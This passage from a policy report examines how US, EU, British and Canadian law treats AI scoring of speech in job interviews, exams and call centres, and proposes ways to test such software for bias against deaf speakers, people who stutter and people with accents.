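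The regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, how good and how recent the testing was, and what they did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test for the problems their tool is likely to have, since an audit by race alone would be a poor defence against a claim from someone who stutters. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, which would help an applicant obtain the transcript and the score.

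California's legislature has tried to add rules on human oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, in October 2025. HR Dive reported that he objected to notice requirements that would have covered "even the most innocuous tools". Legislators passed a new version, SB 947, on 31 August 2026 and sent it to the governor. According to Senator McNerney's office, the bill is meant to stop businesses from relying entirely on software to fire or discipline workers, so it would matter more to call-centre workers with low script scores than to job applicants.

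Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants that AI may analyse their video interviews, explain in general terms how it works and obtain their consent. An employer that relies only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and don't get one. Since January 2026, a broader Illinois law has banned employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, including disabled people. That law requires employers to give notice that they use AI but doesn't require them to test it.

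Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer there couldn't escape liability by blaming the vendor's model.

Colorado came closest to a general duty to look for problems. Its 2024 AI law would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including discrimination based on disability or limited proficiency in English. The state replaced the law before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, drops both duties but keeps requirements for transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), unless a lawsuit by xAI delays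 it.

Applicants in Colorado will be able to correct inaccurate personal information after an unfavourable decision and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. If the attorney general or a court treats a transcript as personal information, a deaf applicant could correct words the software got wrong. But the law exempts many industries, and only the attorney general can enforce it, as the privacy group EPIC points out. An applicant whose employer refused the correction could not sue the employer under this law.

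## The EU AI Act and accessibility rules outside the United States

In the United States, enforcement mostly begins after someone complains. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, instead requires vendors to show that certain products meet its standards before selling them. It also applies to American vendors if people in the EU use their products. But in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties for hiring and education by 16 months, to December 2027.

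A one-way video interview can show how the rules work. Suppose software transcribes applicants' answers, scores them and gives a recruiter a ranked list.

### Why the interview counts as high-risk

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating job candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them to decide who goes further. The example includes systems that process video or talk to the applicant through an avatar. The guidelines were a consultation draft, so the final wording may differ.

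The high-risk label still applies when a recruiter makes the final decision, because it depends on what the software is for. It also applies when an employer buys the speech recogniser and the scoring model separately, since the Commission treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

Software that only transcribes interviews is harder to classify. The Act exempts preparatory tasks, and the Commission's example from university admissions includes "text and speech processing". A vendor could argue that transcribing answers for a recruiter is similar. However, the Commission's draft denies the exemption to functions whose output materially influences how someone examines an individual case, and a transcript could have that influence. In the subtitle experiment described earlier, transcription errors lowered people's ratings of a speaker even though no software scored the speaker.

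In education, whether scoring software is high-risk depends on how the result is used. Software is high-risk if it grades an exam that counts towards a final mark or decides which level a student joins, but not if it only gives students feedback on their pronunciation. A European equivalent of the Texas speaking test would probably be high-risk if schools used it to assign pupils to English classes.

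Software that people choose to use outside school is high-risk only if it leads to a credential that public authorities recognise. Duolingo's English exam could therefore be high-risk even if its language-learning app isn't, although the draft doesn't discuss commercial English exams. Annex III also lists software that monitors and evaluates workers, which would include call scoring.

### Duties of vendors and employers

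The Act calls the vendor the "provider" and gives it most of the work:

| Subject | Vendor | Deployer, such as an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and look for bias | Make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions, with results for specific groups "when appropriate" | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
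| Accessibility | Meet EU accessibility requirements | No separate duty in the Act |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Information | Explain the system's limits to the deployer | Tell applicants and workers that it uses the system |

An employer that puts its own name on the product, or substantially modifies it, takes on the vendor's duties.

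These duties address many of the problems in earlier sections, but the wording leaves a lot of room. A test sample can represent the population and still be too small to measure errors for a minority. If 1% of applicants stutter, a representative sample of 1,000 includes about ten of them. Suppose their individual word error rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of their average is then

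15 / √10 ≈ 4.7 points,

so the vendor could easily mistake an error rate of 20% for one of 12%. With 100 such speakers, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points. A vendor that wants to know how its product works for people who stutter has to recruit more of them than a representative sample would include.

The phrase "when appropriate" could also let a vendor publish results by sex and age but none for deaf speakers. An employer could still ask for the missing results before buying.

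Human oversight helps only if the reviewer can detect the error, and a recruiter can't notice that a sentence is missing from a transcript without the recording. The Act requires vendors to design systems so that reviewers can stay aware of their tendency to trust software too much, but it doesn't require reviewers to listen to the recording.

Under the EU AI Act, vendors of hiring and education systems check their own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the Act requires outside assessors only for some biometric systems.

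### What applies today

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable shortly before the high-risk duties were due to start. Its text, dated 8 July and published on 24 July, gives these dates, some of which carry over from the original Act:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
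| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring, education and worker management, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

An AI interviewer in the EU must already identify itself as an AI, but its vendor doesn't yet have to meet the Act's requirements on representative data, accuracy or accessibility. Enforcement of the current rules may also vary by country. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but can use them only once their countries have set them up.

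Products already on the market may avoid the high-risk duties for much longer. If a private employer uses a model of interview software first sold before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Until then, new customers can keep buying the old model. Interview vendors update their products often, so many will probably lose this exemption, but the exemption gives them a reason to describe a new speech recogniser as a minor update. Replacing the recogniser can matter more to nonstandard speakers than any other change.

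The amendments also make it easier to look for bias. Employers may now use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when that is strictly necessary and other data would not work. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards and not pass it to other parties. Under the same article, employers have no obligation to look for bias or correct it in this way. The restriction on sharing could make it harder to combine results from several employers, each of which may have only two or three deaf applicants a year.

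No harmonised standard sets a maximum error rate for any group of speakers. Harmonised standards are technical specifications, and a vendor that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the only standard published so far covers vendors' quality management, and the rest are still in development. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which is one reason for the postponement.

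### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5 of the Act already prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's examples include emotion recognition during recruitment, so the ban covers applicants as well as staff. A system that falls under both the ban and the high-risk rules is prohibited, whatever safeguards the vendor adds.

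The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, as Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) points out. A model that reads only a transcript falls outside it. The table applies this limit and the Commission's draft definition of emotion to common speech measures:

| What the software does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Reports from the voice that an applicant is angry | Banned |
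| Calls the same result an "angry attitude" | Banned, because the label makes no difference |
| Measures loudness, pauses or speaking rate without inferring an emotion | Not banned, but high-risk if it affects a hiring score |
| Rates how confident an applicant's voice sounds | Unclear |
| Rates enthusiasm from a transcript alone | Not banned, but high-risk if it affects a hiring score |
| Detects a customer's anger from the customer's voice | Not banned, but high-risk |

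The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, embarrassment and excitement, but not confidence. The Commission says the list is not exhaustive and the concept of emotion should be read broadly. A vendor that sells a vocal "confidence" score is therefore taking a risk, especially if the model works by detecting nervousness.

The rule in the last row leaves a gap in call centres. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) confirms that software is allowed to track customers' emotions, and an employer might then use the results to judge the worker on the call. That use would be high-risk under the Act, but the ban might not cover it.

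The Commission's reasons for concern apply strongly to nonstandard speakers. It says that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person expresses them inconsistently. Software would make this kind of mistake if it interpreted a deaf speaker's pitch as anger or a stuttering block as anxiety. But the ban doesn't stop software from lowering a score for the pause itself, so an applicant who stutters could lose just as many points from a speaking-rate measure, which doesn't involve emotion.

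### What accessibility law adds

The European Accessibility Act, Directive (EU) 2019/882, has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers listed consumer products and services, including computers, banking, e-books and online shopping. Job interviews and exams are not on the list. A company that sells an English exam online must make the website where people buy it accessible, but it is doubtful that the directive covers the exam itself. An older directive covers public bodies' websites and apps, so it can apply to the recruitment portal of a ministry or public university.

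The AI Act may fill much of this gap from December 2027. It requires vendors to ensure that high-risk systems comply with accessibility requirements "in accordance with" both directives. This could mean that every scored interview must meet those requirements, or only those using systems the directives already cover. The broader reading better fits the Act's aim of accessibility by design, since the narrower one would add almost nothing.

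The requirements would be useful in a video interview. The European technical standard, EN 301 549, calls for captions on recorded video, which would have given D.K. the subtitles she says were missing. Under the Accessibility Act, a product or service that requires people to speak must also offer at least one way to use it without speaking. An interview could meet this requirement by accepting typed answers.

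Typed answers would avoid both transcription errors and pause measures, but they would not suit deaf applicants who are more fluent in a sign language than in writing. They also can't replace speech in a speaking exam. Neither directive limits how many errors a speech recogniser may make or protects someone who has an accent but no disability.

European equality law already covers some of these cases. Directive 2000/78/EC requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation to disabled applicants unless the burden is disproportionate, much as American law does. Directive 2000/43/EC prohibits unjustified practices that put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, which could help applicants with some accents. Data protection law also restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. These laws apply whether or not the AI Act's duties have started,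 but the applicant usually has to discover the problem and bring the claim.

### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Equality Act 2010 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments when a practice puts a disabled applicant at a substantial disadvantage. This duty applies only if the employer knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, about the disability and the disadvantage. The employer can't charge the applicant for the adjustment.

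*Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017) shows how the duty applies to an automatically marked test. Terri Brookes, who had Asperger's syndrome, asked to give short written answers in an online multiple-choice test. The employer refused, she narrowly failed, and an appeal tribunal upheld her claim. Testing applicants' judgement was a legitimate aim, but the employer could have done it in another way. Someone who stutters could make a similar argument about an interview that measures problem solving through speech.

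Exam bodies also have to make adjustments, but they don't have to lower the standard of competence an exam certifies. A candidate who stutters could argue that a spoken English exam should measure intelligibility without counting pauses, and the exam body could reply that fluency is part of the standard.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reported on its audits of AI recruitment tools in November 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from details such as names. The regulator warned that such guesses are not accurate enough to monitor bias. A HireVue study that used software to guess applicants' groups from video images had a similar problem. The audits did not measure how well speech recognition works for different speakers,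 so they provide no evidence that British interview software is accurate across speakers.

### Canada

Canada's standard deals most directly with disabled people whom AI misjudges. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published it as CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the standard, organisations should involve disabled people throughout the design and use of AI and check whether a system works as well for them as for others. When AI makes decisions about disabled people, the organisation should offer an equivalent alternative, such as a decision by a person who understands their needs. The standard also notes that a system can be accurate on average but fail people who differ from most of its data.

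The standard is voluntary unless the government adopts it in regulations under the Accessible Canada Act. That law covers federal bodies and federally regulated industries such as banking and telecoms, so adoption would not bind most private employers. But human rights laws require Canadian employers to accommodate disabled applicants up to the point of undue hardship, and a tribunal could use the standard as evidence of what an employer might reasonably have done.

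### Objections on cost and on gaps

Vendors and employers object mainly to the cost of the EU's rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent changes are mostly cosmetic because they only provide more time. The EU accepts that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, partly because vendors have had to prepare without the promised standards.

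That supports publishing clear standards, but it is a weaker argument against testing, because a vendor can test a product once and spread the cost across its customers. If a test with deaf speakers and people who stutter cost €100,000, a vendor with 200 customers would need €500 from each. A start-up with five customers would need €20,000 from each, so the objection is much stronger for small firms. The amendments give small and medium-sized vendors a simpler way to meet the quality-management rules, but they don't reduce the cost of recruiting speakers, which a shared set of test recordings would do.

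Disability groups object that the rules do too little. The European Disability Forum, an umbrella organisation, campaigned for accessibility duties on all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Such a rule would cover interview software that only transcribes, whether or not it counts as high-risk. The postponement and the exemption for existing products could also leave applicants facing unvalidated scores for years.

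Defenders of the delay can argue with some force that duties without standards would produce paperwork of uncertain value, but this doesn't justify exempting older products after the standards arrive. Equality law still applies, as they can also point out, but it is a poor substitute because an applicant has to suspect a transcription error before challenging it.

A fixed limit on each group's average error rate, intended to close the gap, could block software that works well for some deaf and hard of hearing speakers, or approve software that is useless for others. Zhao and colleagues found in their audit that error rates for these speakers vary widely with how intelligible they are.

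## What validation could be required before and during use

A limit on speech recognition error rates would have resolved few of the cases described so far, because most concern the score rather than the transcript. The table compares the cases in which software or people judged someone's speech and leaves out audits that measured only transcripts.

| Case | What was judged | Did errors affect the score? | Who tested it, on which speakers | Recourse |
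|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock interviews, Hickman and colleagues | Interview answers | No meaningful bias found | Researchers, by race, gender and first language | Not applicable |
| Online tutoring, Ezema and colleagues | Teaching methods | Yes, more for Black tutors | Researchers, 13 Black and 13 white tutors | Not reported |
| D.K.'s interview | Answers, though HireVue denies that AI scored them | Unknown | HireVue, by race, sex and age, not deafness | Legal complaint, undecided |
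| D.K.'s calls | Keeping to the script | Yes, by her account | No known test | Intuit moved her to text chat |
| Philippine AI interviews | Answers, judged by recruiters | Not measured | Researchers, all applicants together | One group could choose a human interviewer |
| Texas speaking test | Spoken English | Unknown | The state, by grade | Human review, $50 if the score doesn't rise |
| Duolingo's experimental scorer | Pronunciation | Poor sound probably lowered Windows users' scores | The company, by gender, computer and language family | Not applicable |
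| Call-scoring products | Whole calls | Unknown | Observe.AI, using altered text | Some managers can change scores |

In the two studies that isolated transcription, errors averaged out in long interview answers but not in single utterances from lessons, so a deployer can't assume that either result holds for another task. None of these vendors and deployers has published separate scores for deaf speakers or people who stutter. Recourse usually depended on someone suspecting an error they had no easy way to see.

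### What testing standards ask for

The best-known American guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists published in 2014. Burstein and LaFlair (2025), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, list the five kinds of evidence it recommends. Both work at Duolingo, so they write as test makers. The right-hand column applies each kind to an automated interview:

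| Evidence about | What an employer might check |
|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the questions and scored features match the job |
| Response processes | Whether low scores come from weak answers or from trouble with the captions |
| Internal structure | Whether each question works the same way for equally able people in different groups |
| Outside measures | Whether scores predict job performance |
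| Consequences | How recruiters use the scores, and who loses by it |

Burstein and LaFlair also describe the measurement theorist Kane's view that anyone who uses a test score assumes at least three things: that the scoring is appropriate and unbiased, that the person would get a similar score on another occasion, and that the score indicates how they would perform outside the test. Each assumption depends on the one before, so if the scoring is biased against a group, good evidence for the later assumptions can't make up for it. For example, HireVue's correlations with job performance don't justify the score of a deaf applicant whose transcript is mostly wrong.

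*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson and colleagues, 2012) gives guidance specifically for scoring software. It recommends checking whether the software suits the purpose of the test and works across different tasks, and whether its scores agree with human scores and relate sensibly to independent measures. It also recommends examining the consequences for subgroups.

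The 2014 standards are under revision. According to the June *President's Message* (2026) from NCME, the association of measurement specialists, the new version was on track for public comment in early autumn.

### A job analysis

Before testing any software, an employer could be required to show that the job requires what the software scores. Workers in that job and their supervisors would list its speaking tasks, who listens, and how well the listener has to understand. The employer would then drop any scored feature that none of the tasks requires. An employer hiring call-centre workers would keep intelligibility, for example, while one hiring programmers would probably drop speaking rate.

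This analysis might take a few days for each type of job, and employers with similar jobs could share the work. It is also easy to evade, because nearly every job involves some talking and an employer can write "excellent communication" into the description to justify almost any measure. The analysis is only useful if it states how well the employee must communicate, such as clearly enough for customers to follow instructions over the phone. Many people who stutter meet that standard even though they pause often.

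Managers may also describe the speech they are used to rather than the speech the job requires. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić want institutions to reconsider how they define competence, and a job analysis that consults only current managers is unlikely to lead them to do so.

### Error rates on the deployer's own recordings

A vendor's average error rate may have been measured with accents, questions and microphones that differ from those in actual use. The British Council's *Considerations in the development and validation of automated speaking assessment* says that if the Council launched its own placement test in countries with other accents, it would need to validate the speech recogniser on learners from those countries. The paper also notes that automated scoring is more reliable when speech is predictable, so good results on reading aloud are weak evidence of accuracy on open interview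 questions.

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes a minimum audit. A pilot can be small, but the auditors must report how many speakers and minutes of audio they used, on which devices and in what conditions. Claims about real use need larger samples and confidence intervals. Fluent members of each speech community should help judge the results, and when the stakes are high, a local expert in the subject should help too.

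The cost is moderate. If an employer pays 50 speakers from each of four groups $50 each to answer its questions for ten minutes, it spends $10,000 for about 33 hours of audio. If an accurate transcript takes five hours of work per hour of audio, at $30 an hour, transcription adds about $5,000.

A rule would have to specify the method closely, because small choices can change the result. Mei and colleagues found that Whisper was significantly more accurate than Amazon's recogniser for speakers with aphasia when the researchers cleaned the text lightly, but significantly less accurate when they cleaned it thoroughly. Averages for broad groups also hide differences. The average error rate was 13% for people with fluent aphasia, 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia and 7% for people without aphasia. Whisper ranked third of six services for the mildest type and last for the most severe. Mei and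 colleagues also want auditors to count invented text separately, since word error rate counts both invented phrases and transcribed stutters as inserted words.

Even a careful audit of word error rate tests only the transcript, so word error rate is a poor basis for approving or banning a product. It works better as an inexpensive first check that shows where to test the scores.

### Human and software scores for the same recordings

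This test extends the comparison suggested for D.K.'s interview. The software would score each recording in a set twice, once from an accurate human transcript and once from an automatic one, and trained people would rate the same recordings. Any difference between their ratings and the software's scores from the human transcripts would come from the model or the raters.

Having two people each rate 200 recordings of 15 minutes would take 100 hours and cost $4,000 at $40 an hour, plus the cost of transcripts. This test is the most informative on the list for its price, but only the vendor or a deployer with access to the model can run it.

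When machine scores are validated against human ratings, the raters' prejudices affect the result. Having some raters listen to the recordings and others read accurate transcripts would expose part of the problem, because only the listeners can react to the accent. For deaf speakers, at least one rater should be used to deaf speech, or the human scores will contain the same misunderstandings as the machine's.

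Some products also write summaries for recruiters. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026), which proposes reforms to technical interviews, recommends that employers check these summaries against the source material for omissions and for errors that affect some groups more than others.

### Pass rates and small groups

Comparing pass rates by group needs no access to the model, and it measures what applicants care about. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* would extend the comparison to every stage, including interviews that end early and candidates who withdraw. Withdrawals matter because someone whom the software keeps interrupting may give up, and would not be counted as a failure.

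For rare disabilities, the main obstacle is the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between pass rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, two equal groups each need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For pass rates of 40% and 50%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 per group. If 1% of applicants stutter, an employer with 10,000 applicants has about 100 who do.

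The employer can do somewhat better by comparing them with everyone else, since the larger group's pass rate is then almost exact. The table shows the numbers needed when other applicants pass at 50%:

| Pass rate of people who stutter | People per group, equal groups | People who stutter, compared with all others | Total applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,562 | 785 | about 79,000 |
| 40% | 385 | 191 | about 19,000 |
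| 30% | 91 | 42 | about 4,200 |

An employer with 10,000 applicants would have only a little over a 50% chance of detecting the ten-point gap. Mei and colleagues say aphasia affects 0.06% of the population, so the same employer could expect at most six applicants with it. If a rule required employers to compare pass rates by disability, most would therefore find "no significant difference", whether or not their software was fair.

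### Ways round the sample size

The comparison of transcripts needs far fewer people, because each speaker serves as their own control. Suppose automatic transcription lowers the scores of people who stutter by 0.15 standard deviations on average, and the size of the change varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.4. Detecting the loss with 80% power takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 / 0.15)² ≈ 56 people.

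A hundred speakers would be plenty. This test wouldn't detect a penalty for pauses, but a vendor could check for one by shortening the silences in each recording and scoring it again.

A vendor can recruit volunteers instead of applicants for validation. *Stuttering advocates data insights* (2025) describes this approach in a project to collect about 50 hours of stuttered English. Volunteers with nothing at stake may speak more easily than they would in a real interview, so their results could look too good. They also need a reason to trust the vendor. In *Govern With, Not For*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how people who stutter in the United States and China want organisations to govern their speech data. They argue that weak protection of contributors' rights discourages marginalised communities from taking part.

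Vendors could also share a test. An outside body would hold recordings from several hundred speakers, run each product on them and publish the results. It would have to keep the recordings secret, because a vendor that trained on them would get an inflated score. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025), which works on recognition for people with speech disorders, kept its test data private in a competition for developers. A shared test would spread the cost but couldn't cover each employer's questions and audio, so deployers would still need to run a small check of their own.

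Individual accommodation doesn't require statistics. An applicant who stutters can have a person score their interview even if nobody knows how the software generally scores people who stutter. But accommodation doesn't help applicants who don't ask for it, and the employer learns nothing about them.

### Asking about disability

Comparing real applicants by disability requires knowing who is disabled. American law generally bars employers from asking before a job offer, and many applicants would rather not say. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* would limit disability data to what is lawful and voluntary, which protects applicants but can distort the comparison.

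Suppose 40 of 100 applicants who stutter pass, compared with 50% of other applicants. If a survey after the decision gets answers from 60% of the 40 who passed and 40% of the 60 who failed, it will find 24 passes and 24 failures. The survey will therefore show a 50% pass rate for applicants who stutter and miss the gap.

Where the law allows, an outside body could ask applicants about disabilities when they apply, keep the answers from the employer and report only totals. Even totals can identify people, because a recruiter who reads that both applicants who stuttered failed may remember who they were. Suppressing results for groups smaller than ten would prevent this, but would leave most employers with no result. Using software to guess from recordings who stutters is worse, since it creates health information that applicants never agreed to provide. For rare disabilities, tests with paid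 volunteers are more private and more accurate.

### An alternative format before the interview

A rule could require employers to tell applicants, in the interview invitation, that software will transcribe or score their speech and what it measures. The invitation would also have to offer another format, such as a live interviewer, written answers or a score based on a human transcript, which applicants could choose without giving a reason. This would have only partly helped D.K., because she knew how to ask for captioning and, by her account, still didn't get it.

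The cost of offering human interviews depends on how many applicants accept. In the Philippine experiment, 22% of applicants who made a choice preferred a person. At that rate, an employer with 10,000 applicants would conduct 2,200 human interviews. At 20 minutes each and $40 an hour, they would cost about $29,000, or roughly $3 per applicant.

Making the formats comparable is harder. A live interviewer can rephrase a question, and applicants can edit written answers, so a score of 70 may not mean the same thing in each format. To check this, the employer could give a sample of volunteers both formats and compare their scores. Recruiters may also hold an applicant's choice of format against them. Hiding the format from whoever makes the decision would help with this.

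### Human review of low-confidence recordings

The software could pass a recording to a person when the recogniser has low confidence in its transcript. Testing companies already do versions of this. IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* calls a mix of human and automated marking essential for now, though IELTS has a commercial interest in that view because it sells an exam that uses human examiners.

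Speech recognition software gives high confidence scores to some of its worst transcripts. Suppose 200 of 10,000 interviews have transcription errors serious enough to change the result, and the software flags 500 recordings for review, including 120 of those 200. Reviewing the flagged recordings for 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, or $5,000 at $40 an hour, and leaves 80 interviews with serious errors among the 9,500 that nobody checks. A random check of 2% of those 9,500 would find one or two of the 80, and a deployer could easily conclude that the unflagged transcripts were reliable.

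Reviewers also have to listen to the recording without the automatic captions, because of the effect faulty subtitles had in *Lost in Transcription*. If the recogniser flags mostly deaf or accented speakers, those applicants may wait longer for a decision. A deadline for reviews would limit the delay.

### Retesting after updates

Speech recognition products change faster than researchers can audit them. By the time Mei and colleagues published their audit in June 2026, Google had released two newer versions of the model they tested and classed the original as a legacy system.

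A vendor could keep a fixed set of recordings, with accurate transcripts and human scores, and run every new version of its scoring system on them before release. If the average score for any group of speakers fell by more than an agreed amount, people would investigate before customers received the update. After the first test, repeating it requires little more than computing time and secure storage.

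The requirement could also hold back improvements. Whisper's newer version made fewer errors with stuttered speech, and a slow approval process would have kept people who stutter on the older one. An automatic comparison that takes a day avoids most of that delay. But vendors will gradually tune their products to a test set they see often, so part of it needs replacing each year. Employers that buy a recogniser and a scoring model separately need a warning whenever either changes.

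### Access to one's recording and transcript

Applicants, pupils and workers could receive their recording and transcript before a score counts, with a few days to report mistakes. Someone would check the disputed words against the recording, correct the transcript and have the software score it again. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* similarly proposes that candidates and assessors be able to flag incorrect records. The deployer could also count how often a correction changed a score.

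Test makers can object that recordings reveal questions they want to reuse, but secure viewing solves most of that problem. Employers can object that applicants will improve their answers while claiming to correct them, but this can be dealt with by checking the corrections against the recording.

The burden that correcting transcripts puts on applicants is more serious. At the average error rates in the audit of deaf and hard of hearing speakers, the transcript of a 1,500-word interview would contain about 75 mistakes for a hearing person and 790 for a deaf or hard of hearing one. Nobody should have to make 790 corrections to get a fair score, so above some number of errors, the deployer should pay for a new transcript. Correcting the transcript also can't fix penalties for pauses or tone, which don't appear in the text.

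### Bans, audits or accommodation

The case for barring speech scoring from hiring and other high-stakes decisions rests largely on the sample-size problem. The people with the worst transcripts often belong to groups too small for ordinary monitoring to protect, and they bear the risk while vendors and employers get the savings. *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, a review by Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025), warns more broadly that presenting AI as a cure for human prejudice directs attention to technical fixes while making inequality in hiring harder to see. It calls for a "chain of responsibility" shared by the parties involved, but not for a ban.

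A general ban would return applicants to human interviewers, who also penalise accents. In the American experiment with recorded interviews, software put more minority applicants in the top tenth than recruiters did. The argument for banning particular measures is much stronger. Scoring pauses, speaking rate or tone for a job that doesn't depend on them has little benefit to offset the harm, and a ban on it would be easier to enforce than a standard of fairness.

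Supporters of mandatory audits doubt that vendors will look hard for their own faults. Sharad Goel, a co-author of the 2020 dialect audit, said in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret* that audits need independent outside experts. "We can’t count on companies to regulate themselves," he said. He thought public pressure might persuade some companies to volunteer, but that government agencies might have to impose more oversight. Mei and colleagues also suggest that companies may cherry-pick results in their own audits. Even a mandatory audit can miss problems it isn't required to test for. New York City's covers race and sex but not disability or accent, so an employer can comply fully without finding any of the problems described here.

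Many vendors rely on their own studies and leave accommodation to the employer. Talent Select AI infers personality and competencies from the words in interview transcripts. In SHRM's *Employers fear using AI candidate assessments*, the company's Marc Fogel cites a validation study with 66,000 participants. If 1% of them stuttered, the study would include about 660 people who stutter, more than enough to detect a ten-point gap in pass rates. But it could detect that gap only if someone recorded which participants stuttered and compared their results with those of other participants.

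Accommodation is the quickest remedy for the person who gets it, and for very rare conditions it may be the only practical one. It works only if applicants know before the interview that software will process their speech.
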